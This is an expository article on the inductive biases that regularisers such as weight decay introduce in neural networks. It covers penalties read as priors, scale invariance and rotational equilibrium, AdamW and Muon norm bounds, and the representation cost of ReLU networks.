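# Inductive biases introduced by regularisation in neural networks and their interpretability

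## What a regulariser does, and what it would mean to understand one

In machine learning, a regulariser is anything added to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of its simple units responds to the units before it. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A large network can usually match them in a vast number of ways that give different outputs on other inputs, so it needs a regulariser to favour some of these ways over others.

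The common regularisers are easy to describe. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, and early stopping ends training before the network fits the training data as closely as it could. Their effects on the learned function are much harder to describe, because they act on the weights or the training process rather than directly on that function.

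### What the data leave open

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. A hypothesis is any rule that takes those two numbers and returns a verdict. The training loss measures how badly a hypothesis does on the examples at hand, in the simplest case as the share of already tasted mangoes it gets wrong. But the shopper cares about the share of future mangoes it will get wrong. A hypothesis overfits if it does well on the examples at hand but much worse on new ones, and underfits if it does badly even on the examples at hand. The hypothesis space is the set of rules the learner can return. For a neural network, this is every function that some setting of its weights computes.

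A low training loss does not settle which hypothesis to keep. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough that the hypotheses can be counted. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict the output for 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that agree with the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and for each of the 19 possible outputs at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of them give that output. A learner that starts out treating all functions as equally likely therefore still assigns each of these outputs a probability of 1/19 after seeing the data.

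Most people would say 0, because f₁(x) = x fits. But so does

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

since the product vanishes at each observed point. At 0 it comes to −352, which is 9 modulo 19. Both functions have a training loss of zero.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that family size gives no reason to prefer the straight lines to f₂. Although f₂ is a cubic, and cubics are a much larger family and so more prone to overfitting, it also belongs to the family of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That family has 361 members, the same number as the straight lines. A small family protects against overfitting whichever one the learner picks, but the count doesn't show which one contains the true function. Preferring low-degree polynomials is sensible, but it fails badly on the step function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs, which most people would also call simple.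 Past experience can't supply the missing preference on its own, because guessing the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

Arguments of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. A fair objection is that they weight every possible labelling equally, which does not match real data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) argues that no real machine-learning problem fits this assumption. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports a related objection from earlier work, that the theorem assumes uniformly distributed inputs, which real data are unlikely to have. Both objections seem right about real data, but the claim about learners still holds. If real problems are regular, a learner does well on them by favouring regular functions, and that preference did not come from the three data points.

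### Preference orders

That lean is the learner's inductive bias, meaning its order of preference among hypotheses beyond what the data determine. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, treats regularisation as one way of supplying such an order. Some biases rule hypotheses out entirely. For example, a network that applies the same small filter at every position of an image cannot represent most functions of that image, whatever the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following a 1997 textbook by Tom Mitchell, call this a restriction bias and contrast it with a preference bias, which ranks hypotheses but leaves them all available. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for the second kind, called soft inductive biases there, which combine a flexible hypothesis space with a mild preference for simpler solutions that agree with the data. Weight decay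 is soft in this sense because it penalises some functions more than others without excluding any.

Regularisation is explicit when someone writes a penalty into the quantity that training minimises. It is implicit when a preference for some solutions over others arises instead from the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), the architecture or the stopping time. The classic evidence that implicit regularisation matters comes from Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on images of handwritten digits, with no penalty, dropout or weight decay. A width of 32 units was enough to bring the training error to zero. The error on new digits kept falling as the layer grew wider still, although the textbook account predicts that the extra width would only increase overfitting. They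 argued that most weight settings with zero training error in a wide network would overfit badly, so the optimiser must have been favouring the few that do not. Adding weight decay helped slightly. They wrote that "we do not know what this hidden notion of complexity is", referring to whatever the optimiser was favouring.

One way to study an implicit preference is to assume it acts like a penalty that is not explicit in the loss, and then try to find that penalty. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, noting as motivation that the effects of early stopping, small-batch training and dropout are "not always directly interpretable".

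### A penalty is a prior on weights

Write θ for the full list of weights, L(θ) for the training loss and R(θ) for the penalty. Explicit regularisation minimises

L(θ) + λR(θ),

where λ is a number, zero or larger, that the engineer picks. At λ = 0 only fit counts, and as λ grows training gives up more fit for a smaller penalty. The L2 penalty takes R to be the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty takes the sum of their absolute values.

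Both have a reading in terms of probability. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, held before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. In three lines, with D for the data:

−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) + constant

Gaussian prior, p(θᵢ) ∝ exp(−θᵢ²/2σ²):  −log p(θ) = (1/2σ²) Σ θᵢ² + constant

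Laplace prior, p(θᵢ) ∝ exp(−|θᵢ|/b):  −log p(θ) = (1/b) Σ |θᵢ| + constant

The first term on the right of the top line is a training loss. For classification it is cross-entropy, and for regression with Gaussian noise it is squared error up to a scale factor. So minimising a loss with an L2 penalty finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior, with λ = 1/(2σ²), and an L1 penalty does the same for a Laplace prior, with λ = 1/b. (The constant changes if the L2 penalty includes a factor of one half or the loss is averaged over examples.) A larger λ corresponds to a prior more tightly concentrated around zero. The two priors differ most in shape near zero. The Gaussian is flat at its peak, so shrinking an already small weight barely reduces the penalty. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, so the pressure on a weight stays the same as it shrinks, and many weights end at exactly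 zero.

*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) calls this procedure, maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, one of the most widely used optimisation frameworks in modern machine learning. It treats the regulariser as a prior with an explicit formula. But that prior is over the network's parameters, so it doesn't directly show which functions the regulariser favours.

### Why the prior cannot be read as a prior on functions

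Parameter space is the set of all weight settings, and function space is the set of input-output functions those settings compute. The Gaussian prior is defined over parameter space, but the user of a network cares about the function it computes.

A network with a single rectified linear unit, or ReLU, shows the gap. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so with an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a, the network computes a · max(0, wx). With w = 1 and a = 1, this is max(0, x), and the sum of squared weights is 1 + 1 = 2. If we double the incoming weight and halve the outgoing one, the network computes ½ · max(0, 2x), which is still max(0, x) for every x, but the sum of squares rises to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Under a Gaussian prior with σ = 1, the first setting is about three times as probable as the second, even though both compute the same function. The L1 penalty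 also rises, from 2 to 2.5.

Different functions can also have the same penalty. With w = 1 and the outgoing weight a = −1, the sum of squares is still 2, but the function is negated. With w = √2 and a = 0, the sum is again 2, but the network outputs zero for every input. So neither the penalty nor the function determines the other. In a layer of a thousand ReLUs, each unit can be rescaled independently, so a thousand-dimensional family of weight settings produces each function the layer can compute, and the sum of squares has no upper limit across that family. Neyshabur and colleagues used this rescaling in a 2014 proof. One fix is to assign each function the smallest penalty among all the weight settings that produce it, called its representation cost, but calculating this for a real architecture requires a theorem.

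A second difficulty, which would remain even if every function had exactly one setting of the weights, is that the most probable function depends on how the model is parameterised. Suppose a model of lines through the origin stores the positive slope s as s = e^θ, with a Gaussian prior on θ of mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable θ is 0, which gives a slope of 1. But the probability density of the slope peaks at about 0.37, because the exponential squeezes some stretches of the number line and spreads out others. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that rewriting a model in other coordinates can make any setting of the parameters the most probable. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) notes that critics have long raised this objection to MAP estimation.

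Qiu and colleagues tried putting the prior directly on functions rather than on weights. Their corrected objective subtracts a term for how strongly the network's outputs change when its weights change. Computing this term requires choosing the inputs on which the outputs matter. This choice is substantial, and different choices give different objectives. For neural networks, the exact objective also has degenerate solutions of infinite density and can require orders of magnitude more computation, so they used an approximation. In their 2023 experiments, ordinary training with a penalty on weights often matched the approximation in accuracy, though the approximation tended to give better-calibrated probabilities.

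### Three questions

Understanding a regulariser in a way that is useful to people who rely on the network means being able to state which functions it favours, check that a trained network has the property the regulariser was meant to give it, and control that property with a setting that changes the function predictably.

Fitting a straight line through the origin meets all three criteria. The single weight is the slope, so penalising the weight creates a preference for flatter lines. With a loss of half the summed squared errors and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared slope, the fitted slope is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σx² is 10 and Σxy is 20, the unpenalised slope is 2, and setting λ to 10 reduces it to 1, so we can control the slope by choosing λ. We can also work backwards, as Rudoler and colleagues point out for linear models in general. Given the data and the fitted slope of 1, the condition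 for a minimum has only one solution, λ = 10. None of this is guaranteed in a network of many layers, where the weights are no longer properties of the function and we can't read the effect of λ on the outputs from the formula.

A useful answer to the question about functions names the property that training favours, because "simplicity" alone is too vague. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior can pass as a preference for simplicity, because one can always choose a code in which the favoured hypotheses have the shortest descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related complaint about recent explanations of why networks generalise. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small gap between training error and true error. The newer explanations use "simplicity" for a property of the individual trained model, such as a small norm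 (the overall size of its weights), but no theorem connects that property to generalisation.

For some penalties, the formula shows which functions are preferred. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained networks to tell apart two kinds of particle spray from a collider, and penalised the squared difference between the network's output for a spray and its output for the same spray as a moving observer would see it. This penalty favours functions whose output doesn't change with the observer's motion. It made no real difference to accuracy on the original task (94.0 per cent with the penalty, 94.2 without). On sprays from a particle absent from training, the penalised networks scored 0.53 and the others 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With three runs of each kind, that is weak evidence of a benefit. Both versions also used ordinary weight decay "to stabilise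 training", but the formula for weight decay doesn't show which functions it favours.

Checking is hard for neural networks in general, not only for regularised ones. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) notes that analysing even simple properties of deep networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast enough in every case as the network grows. Chaudhuri's later survey reports that formal verification works only on fairly small networks. Testing on samples takes less computation, but it gives little evidence about inputs unlike the samples.

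### The charge of opacity

Neurosymbolic researchers, who combine neural networks with symbolic programs, have turned these difficulties into a criticism of deep learning as a whole. *Neurosymbolic Programming*, a tutorial at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, included "Opaque inductive bias → Brittle model" on a slide of deep learning's weaknesses. It proposed learning models that look more like the code a domain expert would write, so that the inductive bias comes from the programming language itself (programmatic regularisation).

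The evidence above supports the first half of the charge, but the claim that opacity leads to poor solutions is more doubtful. Biases that nobody understood have certainly produced poor solutions. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) describes image classifiers trained on pictures with an added signal that made the classes linearly separable. For some directions of that signal in the input space, the networks ignored it and relied on the pictures alone, a solution that was arguably far more complex and had worse test accuracy. Someone who believed that networks prefer simple solutions would have predicted the opposite. The opacity of the bias kept people from foreseeing this poor choice, but did not cause it.

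A bias can be useful without being readable. Neyshabur's wide networks did better on new digits, although Neyshabur and colleagues could not say what the optimiser favoured. Nine years later, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) still described the full question of why deep networks generalise so well as open, although people were already using them across the sciences. A readable bias can also be wrong for the task. A preference for low-degree polynomials is clear, but it gives the wrong answer on the staircase function.

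## What weight decay does during training

One step of plain gradient descent with weight decay changes a layer's weights from w to

(1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

Here g is the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), η is the learning rate, which scales the step, and λ is the decay setting. Gradient descent on the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights takes the same step, so in this case weight decay is an L2 penalty. Its effect on the trained network varies greatly with the layers around the weights and the optimiser.

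### Scale invariance

Most large networks contain normalisation layers, which bring the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. Batch normalisation, for example, takes a unit's outputs across the current batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a unit outputs 1, 2 and 3 on three examples. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.82, so the normalised outputs are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the unit's incoming weights changes the outputs to 2, 4 and 6, but it also doubles their mean and standard deviation, so the normalised outputs do not change. They also stay the same if the weights are multiplied by any other positive factor, a property called scale invariance.

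An L2 penalty on weights that feed into a normalisation layer can't limit what the network computes. The single ReLU in the previous section needed a larger outgoing weight to offset a smaller incoming one, but normalisation removes that need. Dividing the incoming weights by 1,000 cuts their penalty a million-fold without changing the function, so the layer can compute any of its functions with a penalty on these weights as close to zero as we like. Real normalisation layers add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the invariance fails for extremely small weights. Twan van Laarhoven made this argument in 2017, and Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi built on it in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) to work out what weight decay does instead.

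Layer normalisation, the usual kind in language models, does not have this effect on individual units. It rescales all the units of a layer together, so only the layer's weights as a whole are scale-invariant. One unit can still gain influence if its weights grow relative to those of the other units.

### The balance between growth and decay

Moving scale-invariant weights straight outwards doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction and is perpendicular to w. Doubling the length of w also halves the gradient, because a sideways move of a given size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. By Pythagoras, the squared length after one step is

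‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Without decay the first term is just ‖w‖², so the weights can only grow, and each step turns them less than it would have at their old length. With decay, the length stops changing when the shrinkage and the growth cancel. If we drop the tiny term in λ², that happens when

2ηλ‖w‖² = η²‖g‖², or η‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2ηλ).

The left-hand side of the second equation is the length of the gradient step relative to the length of the weights. For small steps, this is the angle in radians that the weights turn by. The balance tends to restore itself when gradients keep roughly the same typical strength. When the weights are too long, their gradients are small and decay shrinks them, and when they are too short, their large gradients make them grow.

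Image classifiers are commonly trained with a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001. With these settings, the angle per step, √(2ηλ), is about 0.0045 radians, or a quarter of a degree. Turning the weights through a right angle would take about 350 steps if every step went the same way. The angle depends only on the product ηλ, so raising either the decay or the learning rate fourfold doubles it. Stronger decay therefore makes the layer change faster. Researchers use the term effective learning rate for the speed at which weights change in ways that affect the function. Kosson and colleagues measure it by the average angle per step and call the steady state "rotational equilibrium".

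Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, tested the formula at these settings by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection for 100 passes through the data, without momentum. The formula predicts that in every normalised layer the gradient's length will be √(2λ/η), or about 0.045, times the weights' length. The layers started with different ratios but quickly converged to the predicted value and stayed there. Because they all reach the same ratio, one learning rate can suit all of them, an effect Defazio calls layer balancing.

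The derivation assumes that a steady state exists. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, did without that assumption and derived an exact rule for each step. They define an effective step size Φ as η / ((1 − ηλ)‖w‖²), and write ḡ for the gradient at weights of length one. With constant settings, each step multiplies Φ by

B / (1 + Φ²‖ḡ‖²), where B = 1/(1 − ηλ)².

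At 0.1 and 0.0001, B is 1.00002, and Φ stops changing when Φ‖ḡ‖ equals √(B − 1), which is again 0.0045. But Amin and colleagues also solved a normalised linear regression exactly, without noise, and found its balance point unstable, so small departures from it grow. The rule suggests that this happens because the gradient fades near the solution while decay keeps shrinking the weights, so Φ rises until a step overshoots. In ordinary training, random batches keep the gradient from fading, which is probably why Defazio's layers stayed where the simpler formula predicted.

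### Why decay in AdamW is not an L2 penalty

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients.

If we add an L2 penalty to the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient λw by the typical size of each weight's gradient, as it does with the rest of the gradient. Take two weights that both equal 1, with typical gradients of 10 and 0.1. The penalty shrinks the first by about ηλ/10 per step and the second by about 10ηλ, which is a hundred times more. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which applies the shrinkage outside the division, so both weights shrink by ηλ.

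Decoupling also changes how evenly the layers learn. Under AdamW, the equilibrium angle depends only on the settings, while under Adam with an L2 penalty it also depends on the size of the gradients, which varies from layer to layer. When Kosson and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the layers turned at similar speeds under AdamW. Under Adam with the penalty, the speeds differed by a factor of about 30, equivalent to a factor of about 1,000 in the learning rate. AdamW was about half a percentage point more accurate, and forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds under Adam with the penalty roughly closed that gap.

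They then tested whether controlling the angle could replace weight decay. Their modified AdamW kept each unit's weight vector at a fixed length and rotated it, on average, by the predicted equilibrium angle.

| Task and network | AdamW | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, set angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer (accuracy) | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.5% after light tuning |
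| German–English translation (BLEU score) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.7 after light tuning |
| Web text, GPT-2 with 124M parameters (loss) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

In the translation task, the original decay was too weak to matter during the run, so the weights never reached equilibrium. With the same settings, the modified optimiser started at that equilibrium, turned the weights far too slowly and scored only 20.0. These results from 2023 and 2024 are good evidence that decay helped mainly by setting the angle by which the weights turn at each update. They don't rule out some regularisation in layers without normalisation, where fixing the length of the weights can also restrict which functions the network can represent.

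But the learning rate and the decay aren't interchangeable. Kosson and colleagues varied both while keeping their product constant, and accuracy still changed considerably. Biases (the constants that units add to their inputs) usually have no decay, so how fast they change depends only on the learning rate. Decay therefore sets how fast the weights change relative to the biases.

### Bounds on the weights

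AdamW doesn't optimise the loss plus an L2 penalty, and it was unclear what it does optimise until *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) related it to a constraint on the size of the weights. With a steady gradient, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the gradient part of a step moves each weight by about η. Decay moves the weight towards zero by ηλ|w|. The two movements are equal in size at |w| = 1/λ, so any weight with a larger magnitude shrinks.

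Their theorem assumes that every training step uses the full dataset, that the loss is continuously differentiable, and that the learning rate never increases but has an infinite sum over all steps. It also requires Adam's running average of gradients to cover no longer a period than its running average of squared gradients (β₁ ≤ β₂). If AdamW converges under these conditions, it converges to a KKT point of the original loss subject to every weight lying between −1/λ and 1/λ. At such a point, no small change within these bounds lowers the loss to first order. If the loss is convex, the point minimises the loss within the bounds.

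This differs from an L2 penalty, where the loss gradient for every nonzero weight is nonzero at a minimum of the penalised loss because it balances the gradient of the penalty. At the limit in the theorem, a weight strictly inside the bounds has zero loss gradient, as it would without decay.

Xie and Li checked the bound on a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, with decays of 1 and 2. The largest weight should then end at or below 1 and 0.5, respectively. It did when Adam's two averaging settings were equal and when they were 0.9 and 0.95, but it exceeded the bounds at the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only describes where training ends if it converges. Their separate result for finite training time guarantees a bound close to 1/λ only if ηλ is much smaller than 1 − β₂ or the two settings are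 equal.

In ordinary language-model training the bound is probably too loose to matter. At a decay of 0.1 it allows weights up to 10, but in the random-walk model of Kosson and colleagues the typical weight of a scale-invariant layer is √(η/2λ), or about 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.001. Xie and Li also expected weights not to reach the bound when gradients are very noisy.

Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the gradient over time and then sets all the singular values of the result to 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) showed that Muon with decoupled decay of strength λ minimises the loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. As long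 as the learning rate η stays below 1/λ, each step multiplies any excess over the bound by at most 1 − ηλ, and a matrix inside the bound stays inside.

Convergence to a KKT point requires more assumptions. The loss must be smooth (its gradient can't change arbitrarily fast) and the gradient noise must have bounded variance. The learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, so they fall towards zero, though not too quickly. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) proves that weight decay keeps the weights bounded, but the guaranteed rate of convergence is the same without it.

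A bound on a weight matrix's spectral norm is easier to interpret than a bound on single weights, because it limits how much the layer can magnify its input. With a weight decay of 0.1, the layer can magnify its input at most tenfold. But if normalisation makes the network's function independent of the matrix's scale, the matrix can be shrunk to satisfy any bound without changing the function, so the bound doesn't rule out any functions.

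The norms of the weight matrices still affect training. When Muon runs without weight decay, their spectral norm drifts upward. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to growth in the norms of the matrices' rows. Its optimiser controls the row norms separately, which prevents the drift and makes the results less sensitive to the decay setting.

### Decay in language-model pretraining

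Learning rates usually fall towards zero by the end of training, which raises the equilibrium gradient-to-weight ratio, √(2λ/η). The ratio rises tenfold when the learning rate η falls a hundredfold. Defazio proposed that this is why gradients grow late in long training runs. In a language model with 120 million parameters, they more than doubled near the end. His correction multiplies λ by the current learning rate divided by its maximum, which keeps the ratio constant. He compared training with and without the correction on 200 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The correction removed most of the rise in gradients and gave a lower loss.

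The theory only approximately fits transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, because normalisation doesn't directly follow each weight matrix. Defazio treated every matrix except the output layer as normalised. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, used the same approximation to predict which learning-rate schedules work best. One common schedule holds the rate constant for most of training and then lowers it. Under ordinary Adam and Muon, the weights can grow during the constant phase, which slows their rotation even though the learning rate stays the same. Optimisers that fix the length of the weights prevent this slowing, so Graldi and colleagues predicted that the schedule would do worse with them. Their experiments with models of 124 and 720 million parameters supported the prediction. A schedule designed from the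 desired rotation also beat the tuned standard schedules.

Weight decay matters most in practice when engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wider one, which they do because tuning the large model is too expensive. A popular method, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), divides Adam's learning rate η by 16 when the hidden layers become 16 times wider. If the weight decay coefficient λ stays the same, ηλ falls to a sixteenth of its value and the equilibrium angle, by which the weights rotate at each step, falls to a quarter. If λ is multiplied by 16 (independent weight decay), the angle doesn't change.

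*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) compared these options on LLaMA-architecture language models, with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. With independent decay, the best learning rate carried over well from narrow to wide models. It carried over poorly with fixed λ, and training without decay fell in between.

The theory behind μP prescribes smaller relative updates in wider networks, but independent weight decay eventually overrides this scaling. The theory assumes that a weight update aligns with a layer's inputs much better than the weights themselves do, and that this advantage grows with width. In the measurements, the advantage vanished soon after training began. One reason is that the batches contained about a million tokens while the layers were only a few thousand units wide, so contributions from other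 tokens outweighed each token's own effect on the update. μP then served only as a warm-up, with relative updates 16 times smaller at first. A steeper, exponential warm-up of the learning rate could sometimes replace it, but lengthening the usual linear warm-up to half of training could not.

In the ResNet experiments on ImageNet, independent decay again gave much better transfer. As the networks grew wider, however, smaller relative changes gave the lowest training loss, while larger ones gave the lowest loss on held-out images. So even where decay acts only through speed, it can influence which solution training finds.

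### Decay at the edge of stability

Weight decay also affects the curvature of the loss. On a parabola with curvature S, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηS at each step, so it diverges once S exceeds 2/η. In a neural network, the sharpness is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. During full-batch training, it tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near that value while the loss falls unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability. An L2 penalty with coefficient λ adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the sharpness of the unpenalised loss should level off at 2/η − λ.

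In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with two kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every unit to all the units in the next layer, while a convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the image. Decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both, but they behaved differently at the edge. In the CNN, the sharpness still settled near 2/η, and its oscillations died away faster. In the MLP, with both the learning rate and the decay at 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80 instead of the expected 99.98. Decay had little effect on this level until its strength passed a threshold.

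They explain the difference by the direction in which decay moves the weights. Shrinking all the weights can itself lower the sharpness, by an amount that depends on how well the weight vector aligns with the gradient of the sharpness. This alignment is measured by c, the inner product of the two vectors, and α is the rate at which the loss gradient alone increases the sharpness. Once c exceeds α/λ + λ, the effect of decay outweighs that increase and the sharpness levels off early. In their measurements, c crossed this threshold in the MLP before the sharpness reached 2/η but stayed below it in the CNN.

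The stronger decay did not harm the MLP's test loss. The training loss still rose and fell as it does at the edge of stability, so the low sharpness did not mean training was steadier. The networks and dataset were small, and the analysis assumes that a single direction of high curvature dominates. Even so, the result suggests that the effect of λ can't be reliably predicted from the penalty formula alone.

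### Where decay still limits the function

The argument from scale invariance doesn't apply to layers whose scale affects the output, such as, usually, the last layer of a classifier. In these layers, decay combined with the loss still favours some functions over others. If the last layer scores one of two classes 2 higher than the other, the network assigns that class a probability of 0.88. Doubling the layer's weights doubles the difference to 4 and raises the probability to 0.98. Once the network classifies the training examples correctly, larger weights reduce the loss further, while decay favours smaller weights and so less confident predictions. In the ResNet-50 runs of Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, the gradient in the final layer had an outward component, which offset part of the decay.

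Attention layers, which let a transformer combine information from different tokens, are another exception. They score how relevant each token is to each other token using the product of the key and query matrices. The simplest case is a product of two numbers, p = ab. For a given p, half the sum of squares, (a² + b²)/2, is smallest when a and b have equal size, and the minimum is |p|. An L2 penalty on the factors thus amounts to an L1 penalty on the product, which can push p to exactly zero. For matrices, the same holds for the singular values of the product. Some of them fall to zero, which lowers the product's rank, the number of independent directions it can use.

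In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) found that weight decay markedly reduced the rank of the key-query product in trained networks, and of a second product that determines what information each token passes on. This happened even when the network never saw the same example twice, so repeated data can't be the cause. The lower rank could harm language models, and giving the attention layers their own decay setting had advantages.

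The strength of the effect depends on the setting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the rank falls steadily as decay increases, but that the default of 0.1 leaves the attention products at nearly full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the key-query product. The paper also suggests that this lower rank may be why language models pretrained with stronger decay adapt better to later training. In layers at rotational equilibrium, raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 also makes the weights rotate about three times as fast, unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate.

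## Which functions weight decay prefers

In layers without normalisation, an L2 penalty on the weights also ranks the functions a network can compute by their representation cost. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out this cost exactly for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer.

Write wᵢ for the incoming weights of hidden unit i and aᵢ for its outgoing weight. The penalty on the weights, and the cost it implies for a function f, are

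C(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² + aᵢ²)

R(f) = the smallest C(θ) over all θ that compute f.

C excludes the bias terms. For a function that would need infinitely many units, R(f) is the limiting value of C for finite networks that approximate it ever more closely. If the hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, the weights that minimise the loss plus λC(θ) compute a function that minimises the loss plus λR(f). So under plain gradient descent, weight decay penalises functions by R, as long as training reaches the minimum.

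### A penalty on whole units

Since we can rescale a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights against each other, we can pick the cheapest scale for each unit. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

½(‖w‖² + a²) ≥ ‖w‖ · |a|,

with equality when ‖w‖ and |a| are the same size. Rescaling changes the left-hand side but not the right, so the cheapest version of the unit costs exactly ‖w‖ · |a|. This product is the steepness of the unit's contribution on the side where the unit is active. The penalty on squared weights has become a sum of absolute values with one term per unit, or an L1 penalty on whole units. Neyshabur and colleagues proved this in 2014.

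An L1 penalty does not favour spreading a contribution over many units. A contribution of steepness 1 has an L1 penalty of 1 whether it comes from one unit or from 100 identical units of steepness 0.01. If we instead fixed the incoming weights at length one and penalised only the squares of the outgoing weights, the penalty would be 1 for the single unit and 0.01 in total for the hundred units, which would favour spreading. With the penalty on both layers, there is always an optimal solution that uses at most n + 1 units for n training examples, however wide the layer is.

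### The cost of a bend

For a function of one input, Savarese and colleagues proved that

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change in slope, so a bend from slope 1 to slope −1 counts as 2. The other quantity is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right.

We can see where both terms come from by scaling every unit so that its incoming weight is 1 or −1. A right-facing unit, a · max(0, x − b), is flat up to b and has slope a afterwards. A left-facing unit, a · max(0, b − x), has slope −a up to b and is flat afterwards. In both cases the slope changes by a at b, so the sum of the |a| values can't be smaller than the total change of slope. Only left-facing units contribute to the slope at the far left, and only right-facing units to the slope at the far right. The sum of these two slopes is therefore a sum of the a values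 with some signs flipped, so its absolute value can't exceed the sum of the |a| values. By the theorem, the larger of these two lower bounds is always achievable. The straight line f(x) = x has no bends, but its |a| values still sum to 2 because the network has to represent it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

The result depends on leaving the hidden biases out of the penalty, as is usual. If we penalised them too, then by the rescaling argument the penalty on a unit that bends at b would be √(1 + b²) times as large. A bend at x = 10 would be penalised about ten times as much as the same bend at 0, so shifting all the data sideways could change the shape of the fitted function.

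### What the penalty implies outside the data

Straight lines between the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) make a tent with its peak at x = 1, but the data do not determine the function to the left of 0 or to the right of 2.

If the sides of the tent continue outward, the slope is 1 up to the peak and −1 after it. The total change of slope is 2 and the outer slopes sum to 0, so the function costs 2. It needs only two units:

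1 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x).

If the function is flat at zero outside the data, the slope goes from 0 to 1 to −1 and back to 0. The changes are 1, 2 and 1, so this function costs 4. It needs three units:

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

The continuing tent is the only function through the three points with a penalty as low as 2. The slope has to average 1 between the first two points and −1 between the last two, so it must change by at least 2 in total, and any further bend would raise the penalty. Minimising the penalty therefore gives predictions of −8 at x = 10 and −5 at x = −5, although every training output was 0 or 1. Someone who thinks of weight decay as a preference for small or flat functions would probably expect the second tent.

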